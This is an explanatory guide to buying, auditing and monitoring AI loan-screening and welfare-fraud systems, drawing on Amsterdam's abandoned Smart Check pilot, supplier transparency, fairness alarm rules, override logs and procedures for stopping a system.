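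The contract should include test queries in the licence fee or cap their price, because paying for each query can make checking the model expensive. According to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a single explanation from a method like LIME can take hundreds or thousands of queries. At 1,000 each, explaining the bank's 2,960 refusals would take almost three million queries. If the supplier charged one cent per query, the bank would pay about €29,600 a year and would probably stop checking.

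### What suppliers object to

Suppliers have reasons for withholding information, some of them good. One supplier interviewed by Kuehnert and colleagues said of its methods, "that's our edge." Another feared that anything it wrote to a US public agency could reach its competitors through a public-records request. Small firms without legal departments worried most.

The bank can get most of what it needs without exposing the supplier's trade secrets. The recorded income that a caseworker sees is the applicant's own data, and approval rates by group don't reveal the supplier's method. The supplier can let an independent auditor examine the training data and the model and report only the findings to the bank. Casper and colleagues draw on financial auditing, where contracts bind auditors to confidentiality and the law can bar them from conflicts of interest. They add that a supplier's own employees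 may pose a greater risk of leaks, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. In a dispute over an applicant's right to an explanation, EU law leaves the decision about trade secrets to the authority or the court.

Security is a separate objection, because someone who obtained the weights could copy the whole product. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. The auditor can send tests to the supplier's servers, which run them on the full model and return the results without releasing the weights. The auditor can develop these tests on a mock model first. Alternatively, the auditor can work on the supplier's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. As of 2024, how to make remote access thorough, flexible and secure at the same time was still an open research problem. Visits are expensive, though a few days on site would probably be enough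 for a loan model.

Suppliers also argue that access adds nothing to testing. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better for verifying a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which on its own reveals little about what a trained model has learned. But testing from outside can't replace access to training data or internal test results.

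The bank should take the objection about cost most seriously, because the supplier will pass the cost on in its price. A small supplier with twenty customers can't host twenty audits a year. Buyers can share the expense by accepting one independent audit of the common model, then testing only how it performs on their own applicants. Kuehnert and colleagues also suggest that governments tell each other about their experience with suppliers, which costs almost nothing. Banks that jointly ask for the same terms also have more bargaining power than one bank, though they should take advice on competition law first.

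### What the supplier itself doesn't know

Sometimes a supplier can't answer a buyer's questions because it doesn't have the information. Many suppliers build their products on another company's general-purpose model. Suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't describe the training data, licences or inner workings of models such as GPT-4, even when public agencies asked. If the bank's supplier uses such a model to read bank statements, it can describe its own instructions and tests but can't explain why the model overlooked a second account.

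The developers publish little that would help. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. The average was about 41, compared with 58 the year before, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the indicators and some of the companies had changed. Training data was among the most opaque subjects. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. A supplier that chooses a model for its test results therefore can't rule out that the model was trained on the answers.

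In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must document them, and most of the large developers follow a voluntary code. The code includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks the items a developer should give to companies that build on its model. Regulators can get the other items only on request. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a company building on the model can ask for more if it needs the information to integrate the model and meet its own legal duties. The developer may have to answer within 14 days, but can apparently still protect its trade secrets. The bank could require its supplier to make these requests on its behalf and pass on the answers.

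Explanations also become less reliable as they pass from one company to the next. Suppose one company's general-purpose model rates how stable an applicant's income is, and the supplier's loan model uses that rating. If an extra €100 a month raises the rating by 2 points, and each point raises the loan score by 0.5, then €100 raises the loan score by 1. If each company overestimates its own figure by 20%, the combined estimate is 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44, which is 44% too high. An applicant who relied on it would overestimate how much a small rise in income would help.

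*AI Supply Chains* proves a general version of this. Under its assumptions, the error in a combined explanation can grow exponentially with the number of models in the chain. In simulations, combined explanations suggested different changes from explanations of the whole system, and people following them would need more effort to change the result. The simulated models were small and the data artificial, so the size of the effect in a real product is unknown.

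The remedy is to explain the whole system at once, by changing the original application and observing how the final score changes. The supplier can do this if the model's developer allows enough queries at an affordable price. A shorter chain also helps, which is another reason to use the general-purpose model only to copy figures from documents.

*AI Supply Chains* also shows that a supplier that adapts a model can undo a fairness property the developer built in, and that the developer's choice can limit what the supplier can achieve. The bank should therefore test the finished system and ignore claims that the underlying model is fair.

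### Open models, in-house models and walking away

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, would solve some of these problems. The bank or its supplier could run it on its own computers, keep the same version for years, let an auditor examine it, and make as many test queries as its hardware allows. But companies that release a model's weights don't always disclose much else. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both release open models, averaged 81 points in the transparency index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged 30. The bank would also become responsible for security and updates, which the supplier of a closed model normally handles.

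Building a model in-house gives the bank the most control, provided that its own staff really build it. The Ontario college's data scientists used a commercial platform that chose the type of model automatically. They could add inputs, but they couldn't adjust the chosen method and saw little of what the platform did. McConvey and colleagues also doubt that underfunded public institutions can keep enough specialists to build models in-house.

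The bank may need only a small team to build its own loan-screening model, such as a points score or an additive model. If it secured its data export, it would have about 21,000 approved loans to learn from after three years, though the newest would be too recent to show whether the borrowers repaid. The comparison that measures how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model would also show how much the bank would lose by building its own. An in-house model makes much less sense for reading scanned documents, because the bank couldn't match a general-purpose model.

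The bank can reasonably decide not to buy when it lacks information about something it can't check another way. It can do without the weights if it can run its own tests, and without the training data if it can measure results by group and replace the system when they are poor. It should not buy if a supplier refuses to let it test on its own cases, to show caseworkers the recorded inputs, or to export the records. The bank would then have to keep its present process, which has errors of its own, but its staff could at least find out why they had refused someone.

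## How are the requirements kept in force once the system is in use?

Amsterdam's welfare department built its own model, Smart Check, and chose a readable type. Unlike the buyer of a secret model, it knew the training data and could retrain the model when it found bias. The city still abandoned Smart Check after a pilot in 2023. It had opened its files to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, so outsiders can follow the case from design to withdrawal.

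### Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker screens the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted an AI system, Smart Check, to take over the first screening so that investigators could look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

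The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, with 15 inputs. These included assets and earlier benefits but not gender, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in these data: the labels depended on subjective judgement, and more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

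The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It tested the model's first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants.

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
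| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

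To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who didn't, and less weight to the rest. The gap on the city's own measure almost disappeared. But the gap on the fourth measure grew, and so did the model's existing tendency to wrongly flag full-time parents.

The pilot ran for a few months between April and August 2023 (accounts differ on the dates) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot,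 and the city council later agreed. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year, and estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

The city's account of the results is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources disagree about whether the two methods could be compared. Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the old screening, which left nothing to compare it with. Both could be true if staff checked the applications the model flagged but nobody screened every application in the old way.

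The bias result may fairly be described as "inconclusive". Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in thirteen. The evidence of bias would be stronger if the model wrongly flagged more people overall and the rate for women were still 22% higher.

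According to Lighthouse Reports, the model probably flagged too many applicants because its cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants, among whom far fewer cases deserve investigation than in the training data. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, even though anyone can read the model.

### What people concluded from the pilot

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the system's problems could not be fixed. He argued that correcting for nationality would not protect smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that a city should not use past behaviour to judge what people will do. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had asked the city in March 2022 to stop. It considered the system disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

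Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

Berkers is right that the city needed to compare the model with its caseworkers before it could call stopping the fairer option. But his argument doesn't answer the Participation Council, which objected to profiling applicants at all, however accurate the profile. The alderman's reason for stopping was that the city could not rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty, a condition no pilot or caseworker could have met. The city would have had better grounds for stopping or continuing if it had decided in advance how much discrimination it would accept, and had measured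 the model and the caseworkers at the same time.

### A trial beside existing practice

The bank can get the comparison that Amsterdam lacked by running its new system for one quarter without showing anyone the outputs. Caseworkers decide all 2,500 applications as before while the software scores the same files. The bank then compares the results by group, and a senior caseworker reads a sample of the cases where they differ, without knowing which decision came from the software. In a second stage, the bank shows caseworkers the outputs to see how they respond.

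After launch, the bank could keep sending a random 5% of applications, or 125 a quarter, through the old process. This would let it check later whether the system still does better than the process it replaced. Collecting 1,000 of these applications would take about two years, so the sample won't catch sudden faults.

Someone then has to decide whether to release the system. The record of that decision should list the shortcomings the bank knows about, who accepted them, and what would reopen the question. With the figures from the loan example and an invented result for the explanation test, it might include these entries:

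| Shortcoming | Figure at release | Accepted by | Reopened if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank approves group B less often | 62% against 76% | Head of lending and credit committee | The gap widens, or an equally accurate model has a smaller one |
| Reviewing every refusal loses money | About €362,000 a year | Head of lending | Caseworkers reverse more correct refusals than they did in the test |
| Some explanations name the wrong factor | 3 of 200 | Head of lending | A repeat test finds more than 5 |

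Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reviewed an algorithm that selected welfare recipients for re-examination. Its report, *gekleurde technologie*, found that responsibility for the algorithm was poorly organised and that the ethical choices behind it could not be traced. Without a record like the one above, a new head of lending could not tell whether her predecessor had accepted the 14-point gap or never noticed it.

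### Final decisions and overrides

The bank has to monitor its final decisions as well as the model's outputs, because staff corrections can widen the gap between groups even when those outputs stay the same. In the earlier example, caseworkers corrected half of the wrong refusals in group A and a quarter of those in group B. This made the final approval rates 80% and 63.5%, a disparate impact ratio of 0.794. A dashboard that covers only the model would still show 0.816.

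The override log would show it within one quarter. Caseworkers would have reversed 60 of 360 refusals in group A (17%) and 15 of 380 in group B (4%), a difference far too large to be chance. The bank should then read a sample of the files, because reversal rates can also differ when one group has more wrong refusals to correct.

A single override rate for the whole office reveals much less. Suppose two caseworkers each review 740 refusals, 180 of them wrong:

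| | First caseworker | Second caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals reversed | 72 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 2 of 560 | 56 of 560 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |

The second caseworker's choices were no better than picking files at random. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, because it may mean the software has changed or staff have stopped reading the files.

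The rate also can't show how often the system's output leads people to abandon a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes measuring this by counting the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. The bank could have caseworkers record their own decision on 50 files a month before they see the system's output. Once it knows which decisions were right, it can count the switches from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

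Mitchell and colleagues likewise treat the quality of oversight as measurable from behaviour. They also suggest prompts at important moments, such as asking a reviewer what evidence would change her mind. Caseworkers will record honest answers only if the log can't be used against them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that, where managers measure throughput, an override should not harm a caseworker's career.

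### When should a change in the ratio raise an alarm?

The bank receives 2,500 applications in a typical quarter, 1,500 from group A and 1,000 from group B. At approval rates of 76% and 62%, it expects to approve 1,140 from group A and 620 from group B. If it happened to approve 13 fewer from group B, the ratio of the two rates would fall below 0.80 even though the system hadn't changed.

The usual way to measure this random variation is to take the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of:

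√[(1 − 0.76) / (1,500 × 0.76) + (1 − 0.62) / (1,000 × 0.62)] = √(0.00021 + 0.00061) ≈ 0.029

The ratio therefore has a standard error of about 2.9% of its value, or 0.023. If the true ratio is 0.816, about 95% of quarterly figures will lie between 0.77 and 0.86. The 0.80 benchmark is about 0.7 standard errors below the true value, so about one quarterly figure in four will fall below it by chance. If the bank raised an alarm each time, about two years in three would include at least one false alarm, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

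A two-part rule works better. The bank raises an alarm if the ratio is below 0.77 in one quarter or below 0.79 in two quarters in a row. The first part catches large, sudden changes, and the second catches smaller ones that persist.

| True ratio | Alarm below 0.80: chance within a year | Two-part rule: chance in the first quarter | Two-part rule: chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.816 (no change) | 68% | 2% | 12% |
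| 0.78 | Over 99% | 33% | 90% |
| 0.75 | Over 99% | 80% | Over 99% |

Reducing false alarms makes the bank slower to detect a real fall in the ratio. If the true ratio fell to 0.78, the bank would have about a one-in-three chance of missing it for two quarters, so it should also investigate whenever it has another reason for concern, such as a run of similar complaints. An organisation with 500 applications a quarter could expect the ratio to range from about 0.72 to 0.93 by chance, and would do better to calculate it over a full year.

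The bank will want to compare more than two groups, which creates more false alarms. *Evaluation*, a manual page for an audit program, treats a difference in false-positive rates as a sign of discrimination if its p-value is below 0.05. If the bank ran ten independent comparisons each quarter, it would have a 40% chance of getting at least one p-value that low even if the system treated all the groups equally. The bank can set a lower p-value limit for its secondary comparisons, or wait to see whether a difference reappears in the next quarter. A real difference would still need an explanation before anyone could call it discrimination.

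The alarm rule detects changes from the ratio the bank accepted at release, but doesn't test whether that ratio was acceptable. It also doesn't cover the fairness measure the bank chose, which is that people who would repay have an equal chance of getting a loan. The bank can check this measure once a year by repeating its acceptance test on past borrowers, but the test leaves out refused applicants.

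The only direct way to learn whether refused applicants would repay is to lend to some of them. Suppose the bank approved 50 borderline refusals a year at random and 30 of the borrowers repaid. On the earlier figures, it would earn €12,000 on the good loans and lose €40,000 on the bad ones, so the information would cost €28,000. The bank would first have to check that consumer credit law allows such loans. Some of the 20 borrowers who couldn't repay would also be worse off.

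Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that an organisation can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Monitoring therefore can't prevent the first unfair decisions, but it can limit how many follow.

### Logs and supplier updates

When an alarm sounds, the bank needs to reconstruct what happened. Amsterdam had documented its work well, but it could not fully reproduce its results when it reran parts of the analysis for the journalists, because it could no longer recreate the original split between training and test data.

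A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, would specify what AI systems must log under the AI Act. It belongs to the same series as the draft on human oversight that DIN released. The standards bodies sent it out for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish it in May 2027. The draft requires systems to record events automatically, partly so that deployers can monitor the systems. The provider must decide how detailed the logs need to be, based on the harm the system could do. If that harm would be irreversible, the logs must be kept until someone can identify it.

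That principle would often require longer retention than the AI Act's six-month minimum. A loan may take two years to go bad, but data protection law requires the bank to justify keeping personal data that long. The draft also counts the absence of something expected as an event. At the bank, this could be an alert that an income conflict should have triggered but didn't.

The draft has a heading for the people involved in review only in its part on remote biometric identification, so the bank should specify its own override log that records the caseworker's decision, reason and time spent. The draft relies on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard provides the technical basis and the European one links it to the AI Act. Neither was final in June 2026.

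The bank should test supplier updates before using them on applicants. Suppose it runs last quarter's 2,500 applications through both versions. In group B, the new version refuses 40 people whom the old one approved and approves 10 whom the old one refused. Nothing changes in group A. The ratio falls from 0.816 to 0.776, and a different mix of people can't explain the fall because the applicants are the same. If the bank installed the update without this test and waited for the alarm, it would have only about a 40% chance of noticing the fall in the first quarter.

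Public bodies often neglect this kind of control. The Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, tested nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six did not meet its requirements. One of its conclusions concerned agreements and monitoring for outsourced work.

### Complaints and appeals

An appeal can correct a decision without fixing what caused the error. Data School's *Algoritmes in Actie* (2026) describes a woman in the east of the Netherlands who kept receiving parking fines from a city she had never visited. A camera car there misread another car's dented number plate as hers. She could prove her innocence every time, but she grew tired of having to do it.

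The bank should therefore record the cause of every successful appeal and search for other people affected by it. When the self-employed applicant proves that the data feed missed his second account, the bank has to correct his recorded income, repair the feed and recheck earlier refusals of people with more than one account. If the feed still misses his second account next year, he may be refused again for the same reason.

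The number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of errors. The system wrongly refuses about 180 people a quarter, and if only nine appeal, the other 171 may not know anything went wrong. Few appeals from one group could mean that the bank treats it well, or that its members can't follow the refusal letter. A motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the government to tell people whenever partly automated risk selection has been used, and stated that people always keep the right to object. Each refusal letter could include the income the bank recorded and the name of a person who can reopen the case.

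### Do assessments and standards change outcomes?

An impact assessment describes in advance whom a system could harm and what the organisation will do about it. The AI Act will require many deployers to make one, and Amsterdam made several for Smart Check. These assessments and the consultations changed the design. The Participation Council's criticism led the city to drop inputs such as age, and the bias test led to the correction, but neither showed in advance how the model would behave in the pilot.

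The assessments can also go out of date. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the system as out of use. It still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff. The data a system uses can go out of date too. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group that asked ten Dutch municipalities for their impact assessments and bias analyses, warns that an algorithm working from an old record may wrongly decide that someone has no right to benefits because they once had too many assets, even if they no longer do. The bank should treat its assessment as a working document and revise it after every alarm, major update or successful group of appeals.

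Fairness Hazard Analysis adapts a method from safety engineering to the whole decision process, including the parts without AI. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, set out four steps:

1. Map the process, the people in it and the points where someone decides.
2. List what could make each step unfair.
3. Rate the impact and likelihood of each hazard, and combine them into a level of risk.
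4. Change the process to prevent, detect or compensate for the unfairness.

At the bank, the missing second accounts might have a high impact and be likely to recur, which is a high risk in the method's matrix. An alert for conflicting incomes could reduce the likelihood to "possible" and the risk to medium-high, so the bank would still have a reason to repair the feed.

Broccia and colleagues applied the method to hiring at an industrial company and a public university, and found 15 hazards at the company and 14 at the university. Only four of the 29 directly concerned AI. Others included tired reviewers and job descriptions written to suit a favoured candidate. Two analysts worked separately before comparing their lists, and more than half of the hazards in each organisation appeared on only one analyst's list. A bank that gives the task to one person is therefore likely to miss many hazards.

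Staff at both organisations found most of the hazards realistic and most of the remedies useful, but the study didn't measure whether hiring became fairer. The company accepted that the format of a CV could sway reviewers, but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal. At the university, participants pointed out informal arrangements that were missing from the map of the process.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, regular management reviews, and correction of faults. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The bank could use it to make sure somebody checks the alarms and follows them up. But the standard sets no limit for the gap between groups or the number of wrong refusals, so a certified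 bank could hold all its reviews on time and still accept poor results. There is little public evidence that certified organisations make fewer wrong or unfair decisions.

The Amsterdam case offers some evidence for a simpler practice. The city set a condition for continuing, measured the results and had an official who was prepared to act on them. The condition was badly chosen, but it led to a decision within months, rather than after the city had used the system on all its welfare applicants for years.

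### Stopping the system

The bank's release record should name the person who can stop the system, here the head of lending, and a deputy for when she is away. It should also distinguish faults that require an immediate stop from those that need investigation. If a broken data feed triples the number of refusals in a day, the deputy should be able to halt the letters within the hour. A ratio of 0.76 in one quarter needs investigation, because the cause could be chance, a change in the applicants, or the caseworkers' overrides. The investigation should have a deadline of, say, ten working days.

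Stopping the software also requires staff who can take over. If a full manual assessment takes 45 minutes, 2,500 applications a quarter would take 1,875 hours, or between four and five full-time caseworkers. Few banks keep that many in reserve. If the software continues to approve loans and caseworkers assess only the 740 applications it would refuse, the work takes 555 hours, or between one and two full-time caseworkers. This partial stop wouldn't be enough if the fault also led to bad approvals.

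Before a restart, the bank should repeat the relevant acceptance tests on new cases, and the head of lending should record why she considers the fault repaired. If she withdraws the system permanently, she has to compare the replacement process with it on the same measures, since the bank's caseworkers may also be biased, as Amsterdam's were. The bank also has to keep the logs for open appeals and contact the people the fault affected, because stopping the system doesn't reverse the refusals it has already issued.
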